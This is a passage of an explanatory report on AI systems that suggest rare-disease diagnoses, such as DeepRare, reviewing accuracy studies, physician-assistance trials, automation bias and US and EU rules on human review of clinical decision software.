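A full list of probabilities can be more useful than a single number. In *Human–Computer Collaboration for Skin Cancer Recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues asked 302 people, most of them doctors, to sort images of skin lesions into seven diagnoses. Their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when an AI model gave a probability for each diagnosis. It did not improve when the model gave only the probability that the lesion was malignant, or showed similar images with known diagnoses. The malignancy probability gave less information about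 which of the seven diagnoses was correct, so the format was not the only difference. When the researchers deliberately made the model's output wrong, even experts became less accurate.

A confidence score can change how people use a model without making them more accurate. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020) by asking people to guess whether somebody had a high income. Participants who saw the score followed the model more often when the score was high, but their final answers were no more accurate. Showing participants which factors had influenced the prediction did not change their reliance in this way.

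Explanations also did little to protect clinicians from AI errors in a medical trial. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), 457 clinicians diagnosed the cause of acute respiratory failure in written cases. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding an image that showed what the model had relied on reduced the loss to 9.1 points, a difference that could be due to chance. DeepRare's written reasons are easier to understand than those images, but they can also be more persuasive when they are wrong.

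Another approach is to record the clinician's opinion before showing the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and other ways of making people think first in *To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 experiment on choosing ingredients for healthier meals. People accepted fewer wrong AI suggestions with these designs than with explanations, but they liked the designs less.

Committing to an opinion before seeing the AI's output can make people reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded an opinion first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. In rare disease, the most valuable suggestion is often one the clinician has never considered, so this resistance could lead to missed diagnoses. A hospital might do better to have clinicians first record the patient's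 key findings, but not a diagnosis.

A plain label, such as the mark Jiang and colleagues use for confident first-choice diagnoses, avoids the false precision of a percentage. They measured how often the marked diagnoses were right, but not how clinicians responded to the mark.

### What US guidance asks of human review

In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether clinicians can review its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software. FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes the current text, which FDA issued on 29 January.

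Software must meet all four criteria to be exempt. The right-hand column applies them to DeepRare and is an inference from the guidance, not an FDA ruling.

| The software must | DeepRare |
|---|---|
| Not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests | Fails if the user uploads a variant file, which FDA counts as a pattern, or an image for analysis |
| Work with medical information about the patient or from accepted sources | Doubtful, because it also searches the general web |
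| Support a health professional's decision, not direct it | Passes with a ranked list for doctors, but not in a version for patients |
| Let the professional independently review the basis of the recommendation | Possible for decisions that are not urgent |

DeepRare's most accurate version, which uses DNA data, would therefore need to meet the FDA's device requirements before a company could sell it in the United States. A version limited to written findings might be exempt.

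For the last criterion, FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data they used and how it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends that the software point out missing or unexpected information about the individual patient. DeepRare's references help meet this criterion but are not enough by themselves. FDA's recommendations do not include a test of whether the written reasons led to the ranking, so software could follow the recommendations and still give a misleading explanation.

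FDA does not consider this criterion met if the decision is urgent, because the professional is unlikely to have time for an independent review. It also warns that people rely more on automated suggestions under time pressure. The newborn with too much ammonia would probably count as urgent, since the condition can damage the brain quickly. Other cases are less clear because, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes, FDA has not explained which decisions are time-critical.

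### What EU law asks of human review

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. According to the International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices*, AI software that is itself a medical device counts as high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale. A commercial version of DeepRare would probably count as high-risk.

Article 14, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for malfunctions and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

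These duties do not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since July 2026, postponed them by a year. They will not apply to a system already on the market by then unless its design later changes significantly, though providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Replacing an agent's central LLM might well count as a significant change, so these agents could soon lose the exemption. Until the duties apply, companies certify AI devices under medical-device law alone, as DQS's *AI Act AI enabled medical devices* describes.

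From August 2028, both sets of rules will apply. The Commission must specify by August 2027 where device law already gives equal protection, so that companies need not meet the same requirement twice. This could still change. *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) discusses a Commission proposal from December 2025 to move medical devices to another part of the AI Act, where Article 14 would not apply to them directly. The July regulation made that move only for machinery. The European Parliament was due to vote on a separate reform of device law in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

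The AI Act's wording on automation bias may achieve little even once it applies. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law puts most of the responsibility on providers and does not adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias. The wording would also be hard to enforce, because an authority can check that a warning exists much more easily than it can check whether a tired doctor remembers it.

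### When a review can catch errors

A legal right to override the software helps clinicians only if they have time to find a reason to use it. They are unlikely to check the reasons and references for all five of DeepRare's suggestions during a short appointment. The quick check of the HPO list should come first, followed by the evidence that distinguishes the top-ranked disease from the second.

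Reviewing the output also takes the right expertise, but more than one person can supply it. A family doctor can find out whether a child has ever had a seizure, but usually can't judge a variant in an unfamiliar gene. A hospital could ask the treating doctor to check the clinical findings and a geneticist to check the variants. Boston Children's used two reviewers in its reanalysis of unsolved cases.

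Clinicians who review the output need access to the original record. A specialist who receives only HPO terms can judge whether they fit a disease, but can't check whether the terms describe the patient correctly. Zhao and colleagues gave DeepRare and five experienced physicians the same extracted terms, which made the comparison fair but would be a poor way to organise oversight.

Finally, reviewers must be free to disagree with the software. They are less free to do so if accepting a suggestion takes one click but rejecting it requires a written justification, or if a junior doctor has to contradict software that the head of department chose. Hospitals can check their records for signs that reviewers are accepting suggestions too readily. DeepRare's first suggestion was wrong in about four out of ten cases when it worked from HPO terms, so clinicians who accepted 95% of its first suggestions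 for similar patients would be approving many wrong diagnoses. A hospital could also plant false findings in practice cases and count how many the reviewers remove.

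## Accuracy on past cases and new diagnoses in unsolved ones

How closely clinicians need to check a diagnostic agent depends partly on how often it is right. DeepRare's best-known result is an average Recall@1 of 57.2% across seven public sets of past cases, using HPO terms alone. The next best method Zhao and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (an early 2025 model) in reasoning mode, scored 33.4%.

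Every patient in those sets already had a diagnosis, so the tests measure how often DeepRare reaches a diagnosis that doctors had already made. They don't measure how many unsolved patients it would help, and there is much less evidence on those patients.

### How DeepRare's accuracy varies

| Test set | Source of the cases | Cases | Recall@1 from HPO terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME | Published papers | 40 | 78% |
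| MyGene2 | Reports uploaded by scientists or patients | 146 | 74% |
| Xinhua Hospital (not in the average) | The developers' own hospital | 975 | 58% |
| MIMIC-IV-Rare | A hospital in Boston | 1,875 | 29% |

The 57.2% average appears to weight each public dataset equally. If so, MIMIC-IV-Rare counts for only a seventh of the average, though it contains 35% of the public cases. The 40 MME cases count for the same share.

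Published cases tend to be clearer than hospital records, partly because the doctor writing one already knows the diagnosis and will probably emphasise the findings that support it. Hospital records contain whatever doctors noticed at the time, including problems unrelated to the rare disease. The case bank also helps on some of the curated sets, because it holds patients very similar to those being tested.

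Accuracy varies a lot even within one hospital.

| Xinhua patients | Number | Recall@1 from HPO terms |
|---|---|---|
| Those in the comparison with physicians | 163 | 64.4% |
| All test patients | 975 | 58.3% |
| Those with exome data | 168 | 39.9% |
| Those whose disease is absent from the case bank | 153 | 37.3% |

The patients with exome data were harder to diagnose from findings alone, perhaps because doctors order sequencing when the findings don't settle the diagnosis. At Hunan Children's Hospital, the figure for such patients was 33.3%. A clinic that wants suggestions before sequencing should probably expect results closer to these two figures than to 57%.

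Adding the variants raised Recall@1 to 69.1% at Xinhua, compared with 55.9% for Exomiser, a lead of about 22 patients out of 168. At Hunan, the lead was about nine patients out of 162, which could be due to chance. Genetic testing had already confirmed every patient's diagnosis in both groups, so the comparisons excluded anyone whose sequencing gave no answer. According to OpenAI, roughly half of rare-disease patients remain undiagnosed after extensive testing. If that applied to the patients a hospital sequenced, DeepRare would rank a confirmable diagnosis first for only about 35% of them, and it would still list five diseases for each of the others.

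There are also differences between specialties. Recall@1 was 66% for diseases of the kidneys and urinary system and 31% for diseases of the lungs.

For diseases with ten or fewer test cases, Zhao and colleagues counted how many had a Recall@1 above 80%. DeepRare reached that level for 31.8% of these diseases and DeepSeek-V3 alone for 23.5%. Most of the diseases have only one or two cases, so reaching that level usually means getting every case right. DeepRare leads DeepSeek-V3 by about 8 percentage points here, compared with an average of about 30 on the public sets. The measures differ, but the comparison suggests that DeepRare's advantage is smaller for the diseases with the fewest recorded patients.

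### DeepRare against five physicians

Zhao and colleagues also compared DeepRare with five physicians, each with at least ten years of experience in rare diseases, on 163 Xinhua cases.

| | Recall@1 | Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRare | 64.4% | 78.5% |
| Physicians, on average | 54.6% | 65.6% |

DeepRare ranked the correct disease first for about 105 patients, and the average physician did so for about 89. Zhao and colleagues call DeepRare the first computational model to outperform expert physicians at this task, although PhenoBrain's developers made a similar claim in 2025.

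DeepRare and the physicians both received only the HPO terms extracted from outpatient notes. The physicians could use search engines and reference works but not AI tools. They could not read the notes, examine the patient or order a test, so the 54.6% does not measure their accuracy in a clinic. DeepRare also normally receives the original note, but it was probably less disadvantaged without it because most of its tools work from HPO terms. It could also search 4,845 past cases from the same hospital, which the physicians presumably could not.

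The Recall@5 gap is harder to interpret because the physicians could list fewer than five diseases if they felt confident, while DeepRare always listed five and so had more chances to be right.

The comparison also left out 37 of the 200 cases because the physicians judged that their notes had too little detail, but a clinic can't exclude such patients. Both sides would probably have scored lower with those cases included, though DeepRare might have kept its lead.

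The result is decent evidence that DeepRare can match or beat an experienced specialist at naming a disease from a short list of findings. It doesn't show which would do better at diagnosing a patient in person, or whether the specialists would have done better with DeepRare's help.

### What an LLM grader can add or hide

A person or a program has to judge whether an answer such as "Ehlers-Danlos syndrome" matches the recorded diagnosis. DeepRare's tests used GPT-4o to check the five suggestions and give the position of the correct one.

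A grader can be too generous with near misses. Reese and colleagues describe a published case of a patient who had a heart attack related to pregnancy. GPT-4's suggestions included peripartum cardiomyopathy, a weakening of the heart muscle around childbirth. This is a different disease, but a lenient grader might accept it because it is also a heart problem linked to pregnancy. A strict grader can wrongly reject a correct diagnosis if it is given as an unfamiliar synonym.

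Errors like these distort the absolute figures more than the comparisons. Suppose GPT-4o wrongly accepted 5% of incorrect first suggestions and made no other mistakes. DeepRare's true Recall@1 would then be 54.9% instead of 57.2%, and Claude's would be 29.9% instead of 33.4%. DeepRare's lead would hardly change, but it could if the grader favoured one system's way of writing. This is a particular concern where GPT-4o graded systems that ran on GPT-4o.

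Human graders are imperfect too. In one study that Reese and colleagues cite, two scorers agreed on only 66% of their scores for 80 difficult cases. Reese and colleagues instead used software to match each answer to the Mondo disease catalogue, and counted a general disease name as correct when the diagnosis was one of its close subtypes. This method is repeatable, but the software could not match 6% of the LLMs' answers to any disease, and some of those answers may have been right.

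### Language models against Exomiser

Zhao and colleagues found that LLMs generally beat older software when both had only the patient's findings. Reese and colleagues found the opposite on 5,213 published cases covering 378 genetic diseases.

| System | Correct disease first | In the first three | In the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exomiser, without genetic data | 35.5% | 46.3% | 58.5% |
| o1-preview (2024), the best LLM | 23.6% | 31.2% | 36.8% |
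| Meditron3-70B (2024), the best medical LLM | 19% | 28% | 31% |

The two results are compatible because Zhao and colleagues tested LLMs against PhenoBrain and PubCaseFinder, and used Exomiser only when they had genetic data. Reese and colleagues tested LLMs without search or other tools, and newer models have replaced all of those LLMs. Reese's team also included developers of Exomiser.

The older tools may have had an unfair advantage in this kind of test because HPO's disease descriptions draw on some of the same case reports as the test cases. Chen's scoring formula had a similar advantage on the LIRICAL cases.

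Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis*, measured this overlap in a later version of the collection that Reese and colleagues used. For 74.6% of the cases, the description of the correct disease cited the paper that the case came from. For 19.6%, the whole description depended on that one paper. The researchers then removed every finding supported only by the test case's own paper and reran Phenomizer, an older program that compares HPO terms. Its Recall@1 fell from 44.8% to 12.2%.

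The lower figure is probably too low for a new patient. If a paper describes six patients with a disease, the correction removes what curators learned from all six, although a doctor seeing a seventh patient could still use it. When the correction removes the whole description, the program has nothing left to match. Phenomizer's real accuracy on new patients probably lies between the two figures. The researchers did not test Exomiser, but it also uses HPO's disease descriptions, so its 35.5% may be too high as well.

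LLMs may also have an unfair advantage, because the same case reports could have been in their training data. Removing entries from a database does not remove that advantage. It is therefore unclear which kind of system would perform better on new patients described only by their findings.

It may also be unnecessary to choose between Phenomizer and an LLM. The researchers trained a small model to decide how much weight to give each one's list in each case. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the LLM, this raised Recall@1 from 16.6% to 21.8% on the corrected data. For 90.8% of the correct diagnoses across their tests, a clinician could still inspect which HPO terms supported the disease. Those terms are easier to verify than an LLM's written explanation, though an invented finding would still count as support.

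### One model on different patients

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, appears in several of these studies, so its scores give some idea of how much the choice of patients matters.

| Patients | Number | GPT-4o correct |
|---|---|---|
| HMS, a German outpatient clinic | 88 | 47.7% |
| RAMEDIS, metabolic diseases | 624 | 35.5% |
| LIRICAL, published cases | 370 | 31.1% |
| Published cases in the ten-language study, in English | 4,917 | 19.9% |
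| Undiagnosed Diseases Network | 90 | 13.3% (anywhere on the list) |
| MME, published cases | 40 | 2.5% |

GPT-4o's scores range from 2.5% to 47.7% across these sets of patients, although the prompts and grading methods also differed. It did best on patients from a clinic and worst on a small published set, so the scores don't show that published cases are easier than hospital cases. A system's Recall@1 therefore means little unless it is compared with other systems' results on the same patients.

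In *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis*, Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues (2025) used expert translations and fixed templates to turn HPO terms into short patient descriptions in English and nine other languages. GPT-4o ranked the correct disease first in 19.9% of cases in English. In the other languages, the rate ranged from 16.9% (Japanese) to 20.6% (Dutch).

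The percentages leave out the cases where GPT-4o gave no diagnosis, which were 247 of the Japanese descriptions and one of the English ones. Including them lowers the Japanese figure slightly, to 16.1%. Even so, GPT-4o can evidently use medical knowledge in languages other than English. Every description followed a template, so the study doesn't show that the model can read a Turkish doctor's abbreviations or notice a negation in a long Japanese note.

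The Undiagnosed Diseases Network is a US programme for patients whom other doctors have been unable to diagnose. In *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network*, Shyr, Cassini and colleagues (2025) gave two LLMs the clinical summaries of 90 patients whom the network's Vanderbilt site had eventually diagnosed. Each summary was written when the patient entered the programme. Two physicians scored the answers without knowing which model had produced them, and a third settled disagreements.

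GPT-4o's list contained the exact diagnosis for 12 patients (13.3%), and the list from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, contained it for nine (10.0%). The programme's physicians had reached the diagnosis through clinical review in five cases (5.6%). When the scorers also counted answers that named the right condition but not its genetic subtype, GPT-4o's figure rose to 23.3%.

This comparison is less direct than DeepRare's. Shyr and colleagues took the physicians' figure from past records rather than asking them to list diseases from the same summary. The models could list many diseases, both genetic and non-genetic, and a match anywhere on the list counted. The difference between GPT-4o and the physicians also comes from only seven patients. Still, a model that names the right disease for one in eight such patients, in five seconds and for about three cents, could be worth consulting if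 checking the wrong suggestions takes little time or money.

### Unsolved cases at Boston Children's Hospital

Researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI used o3 Deep Research, a 2025 model that searches the web and reasons at length before answering, to look for diagnoses in 376 unsolved cases. Specialists had already examined many of these cases several times. *NEJM AI* published the study in June 2026.

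For each patient, the team compiled HPO terms, basic details such as age, occasional clinical notes and a table of filtered variants. The table listed each variant's rarity, likely effect on the protein, ClinVar class and data quality. Most cases included both parents' DNA, which helps identify variants that are new in the child. People had already selected the findings, so the model had little opportunity to invent one while reading notes.

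The team first tried the model on solved cases, running most of them twice.

| Solved cases | Result |
|---|---|
| Various rare conditions | Correct gene and variant in both runs for 48 of 51 |
| Neuromuscular diseases | Correct diagnosis in both runs for 45 of 57 |
| Cases with long-read genome sequencing | Correct gene for 15 of 15, and both disease-causing copies for 12 |

These results probably overstate accuracy on new cases somewhat, because the team used solved cases to improve its prompts. In OpenAI's *How AI Helps Solve Medical Mysteries at Boston Children's Hospital* (2026), Suyash Shringarpure, one of the study's researchers, said the team looked for common mistakes and added warnings about them, such as not to trust a variant supported by too little sequencing data. The recorded answers could also be incomplete. The hospital's Catherine Brownstein recalled that the model seemed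 to get one of an early set of 20 cases wrong, until the team realised it had found a second genetic cause they had missed.

For the unsolved cases, a suggestion had to pass several checks before it counted as a diagnosis:

1. The model proposed a genetic explanation, with evidence and a confidence score.
2. At least two team members assessed it under the ACMG/AMP rules and settled disagreements by consensus.
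3. If they classified the variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, a certified clinical laboratory had to confirm it.
4. The clinical team returned the result to the family.

These checks give good protection against invented variants, because a laboratory can't confirm a variant that isn't in the patient's DNA.

| Group | Yield | Cases diagnosed |
|---|---|---|
| Early psychosis | 13.3% | 2 of 15 |
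| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 10.0% | 10 of 100 |
| Neuromuscular disease | 6.6% | 4 of 61 |
| Sudden unexpected death in childhood | 1.0% | 2 of 200 |
| All groups | 4.8% | 18 of 376 |

The overall yield depends heavily on the mix of cases. More than half were sudden deaths, which may often have no single-gene cause. Without them, the yield would be 9.1%. The psychosis group had the highest yield, but it included only 15 patients, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 38%.

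Doctors elsewhere had already made seven of the 18 diagnoses, but the records available to the reviewers and the model did not include them. These seven are therefore good evidence that the method works. Only the other 11 diagnoses, or 2.9% of the cases, were new.

#### Did the language model make the difference?

Reanalysis often finds diagnoses without an LLM, because knowledge about genes keeps growing. *Reanalysis of genomic data in rare disease* cites a review of 29 studies in which reanalysis solved an average of 10% of previously undiagnosed cases. The Boston yield is lower, but it would be unfair to blame the model for this, because specialists had already looked at these patients repeatedly.

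A closer comparison is Solve-RD, a European project. *Solving patients with rare diseases through programmatic reanalysis of genome-phenome data* reports that the project's researchers used ordinary database queries to search 4,411 undiagnosed cases for rare variants already known to cause disease, which solved 120 cases (2.7%). Several of the variants behind the Boston diagnoses were also already listed in public databases as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, so a simple query might have found some of them too. The Boston study can't show how many because it had no comparison group.

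Other diagnoses are harder to explain as the result of a database query. In one child with early psychosis, the model identified a run of poor-quality readings on chromosome 22 and linked it to the child's heart, immune and psychiatric problems. It proposed a missing stretch of DNA that causes DiGeorge syndrome, although the variant table did not list one. Further sequencing confirmed the deletion. In another case, the model was prompted for a single cause but proposed two genes, LAMA2 and FOXP1, that together helped explain muscle and developmental problems.

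The model also suggested that a variant in the gene S1PR1 might contribute to one patient's vitiligo, a loss of skin pigment. Brownstein said the model had pieced the idea together from several papers, including one from about 2000. The hospital is investigating this hypothesis, which is not one of the 18 diagnoses.

#### The cost of false leads

The researchers did not measure how many false leads the reviewers followed, how long the reviews took or what they cost. Alan Beggs, who directs the hospital's rare-disease research centre, said that the model usually proposed between two and six candidates per case, sometimes none of them right. Across 376 cases, that would be roughly 750 to 2,250 candidates, or about 40 to 125 for each diagnosis. This is only a rough guide to the workload, because the reviewers may not have studied every candidate in detail. The researchers told ABC News that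 the model helped sift the information in "six to 10 minutes per case" (*AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty*, 2026), but specialists still needed more time to check the results.

The reviewers also saw the model's uncalibrated confidence scores and used them to decide where to look first. They may have searched harder for evidence supporting high-scoring candidates than low-scoring ones. Laboratory confirmation would detect a false variant, but not a correct explanation that the reviewers had set aside. The model's suggestions could therefore have included more correct diagnoses than these 18.

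The retrospective study did not measure whether any diagnosis changed a patient's care. One patient, Kyra, was nearly 28 when the hospital told her she had a form of myofibrillar myopathy, a muscle disease that had first affected her at nine. The disease has no cure, but she told ABC News that the diagnosis had brought "clarity and closure".

### Results from hospital use

ThinkRare, a program at the Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario (CHEO), is already used on current patients. It works at an earlier stage than DeepRare, finding children who should see a geneticist. According to the University of Ottawa's *World-first AI algorithm at CHEO speeds rare-disease diagnoses for kids*, the program applies fixed rules to about 300,000 patient charts and flags five to ten children a month. It doesn't use an LLM or name a disease, so it can't invent a diagnosis.

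By February 2026, doctors had referred 41 flagged children for genetic testing, and 70% of those with results had a rare disease (CHEO Research Institute, 2026). *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases* (Spichak, 2026) reported 21 diagnoses by August. If the rate was still 70%, about 30 children had results by then, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 52% and 83%. The University of Ottawa gives a rate of about one third for children referred in the usual way.

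These diagnoses were made in current patients, but the 70% describes only children who met the program's rules and whom a doctor then chose to refer, so it does not measure the accuracy of the program's flags. At five to ten flags a month, ThinkRare would flag 60 to 120 children a year, so doctors probably did not refer all of them. Flagging only the clearest cases can also raise the rate, and CHEO has not reported how many children with rare diseases the program misses. ThinkRare's developers acknowledge that records may be poorer for children who are not white or who live in rural areas.

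Other Canadian hospitals have not yet produced results. In February, McMaster Children's Hospital was completing its own validation, and two hospitals in Alberta were planning. CHEO intends to add LLMs that read doctors' notes, which could find more children but would expose ThinkRare to the extraction errors that affect DeepRare.

The public figures on DeepRare so far measure uptake, not results in new patients. Sixth Tone's *China's DeepRare AI Aims to Speed Rare Disease Diagnosis* reported in February 2026 that more than 1,000 professionals from over 600 institutions had registered since the website opened in July 2025. Registration doesn't show that they used it for patients or that it helped. Xinhua Hospital had also deployed DeepRare internally and was testing it further before wider clinical use.

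The developers planned to validate DeepRare on another 20,000 cases within about six months, but no results appear to have come out by early December 2026. If those cases also have known diagnoses, they could give a more precise Recall@1 and show how it varies between hospitals. To find out whether DeepRare helps undiagnosed patients, the developers would need to follow new patients and count confirmed diagnoses, false leads and the hours clinicians spend on both.

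## Whether AI help makes physicians more accurate

DeepRare's lead over five experienced physicians doesn't show whether its answers would have helped them. A physician may ignore a correct suggestion, or drop a correct diagnosis for a wrong one, so the effect of AI help depends on a balance:

net gain = cases corrected after right advice − cases spoiled after wrong advice

Both terms depend on the model's accuracy, the physician's own accuracy, and the physician's ability to tell good advice from bad. Suppose a model is right in 65 of 100 cases. A generalist and a specialist both use it, and when they disagree with it, each accepts 60% of its correct advice and 40% of its wrong advice. The numbers in this table are invented.

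| | Generalist | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Right without help | 50 | 80 |
| Cases where only the model is right | 25 | 5 |
| Cases where only the physician is right | 10 | 20 |
| Corrected | 15 | 3 |
| Spoiled | 4 | 8 |
| Right with help | 61 | 75 |

The same model makes the generalist more accurate but the specialist less accurate, because the specialist is usually right without it and wrong advice can change those correct answers. A real specialist would probably reject more of the wrong advice than this comparison assumes.

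Trusting the model more would not solve the problem. If the generalist accepted 80% of all advice, right or wrong, the advice would correct 20 cases, but eight patients would lose a correct diagnosis, twice as many as before. The total number of correct diagnoses would rise by only one, to 62.

Automation bias is accepting a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence or one's own better judgement. The opposite error is neglecting correct advice. In the illustration, the generalist misses ten diagnoses through neglect and four through automation bias.

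### Rare blood diseases at West China Hospital

Yu and colleagues recruited 28 physicians, seven at each of four levels of experience. Each physician used real admission records to diagnose five patients with different rare blood diseases. They answered first on their own, then after seeing ten possible diagnoses from OpenAI's o1 (a 2024 model), and finally after reading the model's analysis and reasoning.

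| Physicians | Alone compared with list | Alone compared with list and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| All 28 | p = 0.006 | p = 0.001 |
| Recently out of residency | p = 0.01 | p = 0.003 |
| Attending physicians outside haematology | p = 0.001 | p < 0.001 |
| Attending haematologists | not significant | not significant |
| Consultant haematologists | not significant | not significant |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the help had no effect. The low values are good evidence that the less experienced physicians improved, but they don't show by how much. These physicians did significantly worse than the haematologists at first, but the differences were no longer significant once everyone had the list. The specialists had less room to improve, and 35 answers per group are too few to rule out a modest gain or loss.

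Seeing the model's reasoning as well as its list of diagnoses did not make physicians significantly more accurate than seeing the list alone. This suggests that much of the benefit of a system such as DeepRare may come from naming a disease the physician had not considered. However, the physicians had already answered twice before they read the reasoning, and may have been reluctant to change their minds again. A fairer test would give one group the list and another group the list with the reasoning.

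Yu and colleagues also found that when all ten suggestions were wrong, the odds that a physician's answer failed to improve were about 46 times as high as when the list included the correct disease. After the physician read the reasoning, the odds were about 54 times as high by the same comparison, so the reasoning did not undo the effect of a wrong list.

These ratios are a poor measure of harm. A list without the correct disease is unlikely to lead a physician to it, so the ratios would be high even if physicians recognised every wrong list. "Failed to improve" also covers both answers that stayed the same and answers that got worse. Plausible values for the first ratio range from about 6 to nearly 5,900.

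Physicians rated the incorrect lists poorly, but only after they had learned the true diagnosis, so the ratings are not evidence that they noticed the errors in time.

In practice, the AI's list would often omit the correct disease. The closely related o1-preview left it out of its ten suggestions for about 30% of the 158 records in the first part of the study. Physicians also tended to do worse on the cases where the models did poorly. This overlap limits the benefit of AI help, because a model can correct a physician's mistake only when the model is right.

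### Rare orthopaedic diseases in Beijing

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, tested 42 orthopaedic physicians on 40 written cases, each of a different disease. The physicians first diagnosed every case alone, then diagnosed them all again later the same day after seeing one main diagnosis and five alternatives from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. The researchers warned them that the suggestions could be wrong.

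| | Alone | With Claude's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 27 intermediate physicians | 42.2% | 68.8% |
| 15 senior physicians | 58.7% | 83.3% |

Claude, ChatGPT-5.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored 90% on their own. Every physician improved, by 17.5 to 35 percentage points. Unlike the haematologists, the senior physicians in this study gained a lot, probably because they made many more errors to begin with.

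Of 1,680 pairs of answers, 808 were right both times, 437 were wrong both times, 435 changed from wrong to right, and none changed from right to wrong.

That zero is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because the study barely tested whether physicians could resist bad advice. Claude's main diagnosis was wrong in only four cases, and most physicians in both groups had already got those four wrong on their own, so few had a correct answer to abandon.

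The counts show more about how often physicians did not follow correct advice. Claude's four errors account for at most 168 (4 cases × 42 physicians) of the 437 answers that stayed wrong. For at least 269 of those answers, the physician saw the correct disease as Claude's main diagnosis and still gave a different one. By the same reasoning, physicians accepted at most 62% of the correct main diagnoses that could have fixed their errors.

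The alternative diagnoses sometimes helped too. In a case of asphyxiating thoracic dystrophy, a disease that narrows the chest, Claude's main diagnosis was wrong, but the correct disease was among its five alternatives. Most of the senior physicians misdiagnosed this case on their own but diagnosed it correctly after seeing the list.

The study had no control group that reconsidered the cases without AI, so some of the gain could come from reconsidering them. Physicians might also have remembered which cases had puzzled them. But reconsidering the cases without new information seems unlikely to add 25 points, so Claude's suggestions probably account for most of the improvement.

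A bigger problem is that the physicians could not consult books or websites in either round. The gain is therefore an improvement over memory alone, whereas a careful doctor would look up an unfamiliar disease. The physicians could not look up diseases that Claude suggested either, which may have led them to reject some correct suggestions. The cases were also short texts without X-rays, which orthopaedic physicians normally rely on.

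### A randomised trial with internet search as the control

*A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* reports a trial that avoids several of these problems. The researchers randomised 84 physicians in paediatrics, internal medicine and neurology, of whom 76 finished. Each diagnosed five rare-disease cases from Peking Union Medical College Hospital. The researchers had cut off the case records before any decisive test. After answering from their own knowledge, the control group could search the internet but not use an LLM. The other group could use the internet and RaDaR, a small open model the researchers had developed.

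| | Internet only | Internet and RaDaR |
|---|---|---|
| Correct from own knowledge | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| Correct with help | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| Average time per case | 3.7 minutes | 3.8 minutes |
| Wrong diagnoses held with high confidence | 27.1% | 65.9% |

RaDaR's advantage was 21.4 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 11 to 32. This is the best evidence so far that an LLM can improve physicians' accuracy on rare diseases. In a simple before-and-after comparison without the control group, RaDaR would have appeared to add 36 points, much of which came from using the internet or thinking again. The gains in Beijing would probably have been smaller too if the physicians had been free to search from the start.

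The confidence results are worrying. Physicians with RaDaR made fewer errors, but they were much more confident in the errors they made. Multiplying the share of wrong diagnoses by the share held with high confidence gives the rate of confident errors across all cases:

- Internet only: 72.0% × 27.1% ≈ 20%
- Internet and RaDaR: 50.6% × 65.9% ≈ 33%

RaDaR increased both correct diagnoses and confident wrong ones. A confidently wrong physician may stop looking for the true cause, while an unsure one is more likely to refer the patient. But the confidence analysis was exploratory, and the trial did not test what physicians would do next.

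### Finding rare diseases among other patients

Every patient in these three experiments had a rare disease, unlike most patients in an ordinary clinic. Chen and colleagues tested RareLens with 23 physicians on 371 rare-disease cases and 916 other cases. The physicians first judged each case alone and then saw the system's output.

| | Physicians alone | Physicians with RareLens | RareLens alone |
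|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-disease cases recognised at first visit | 36.9% | 56.9% | 78.4% |
| Rare-disease cases both recognised and diagnosed from first-visit information | 7.0% | 32.4% | 52.3% |

RareLens helped physicians considerably. They recognised more rare diseases without raising many more false alarms, but they still did much worse than the system did alone.

At the screening step, RareLens corrected 49.8% of the physicians' wrong answers and turned 7.3% of their right answers into wrong ones. These percentages can't be subtracted from each other because physicians had many more right answers than wrong ones. The reported figures imply that they were right in about 76% of cases when working alone. RareLens therefore corrected roughly 150 answers and spoiled roughly 70, a ratio of about two to one, whereas the ratio of the two percentages is about seven to one.

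If both percentages stayed the same, AI help would reduce the accuracy of any physician who was already right more than about 87% of the time. Physicians could easily exceed that rate in general practice, where few patients have a rare disease, so "not rare" is usually the correct answer. Overall accuracy isn't all that matters, though, because a missed disease may do more harm than an unnecessary referral.

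### Automation bias when the advice is wrong

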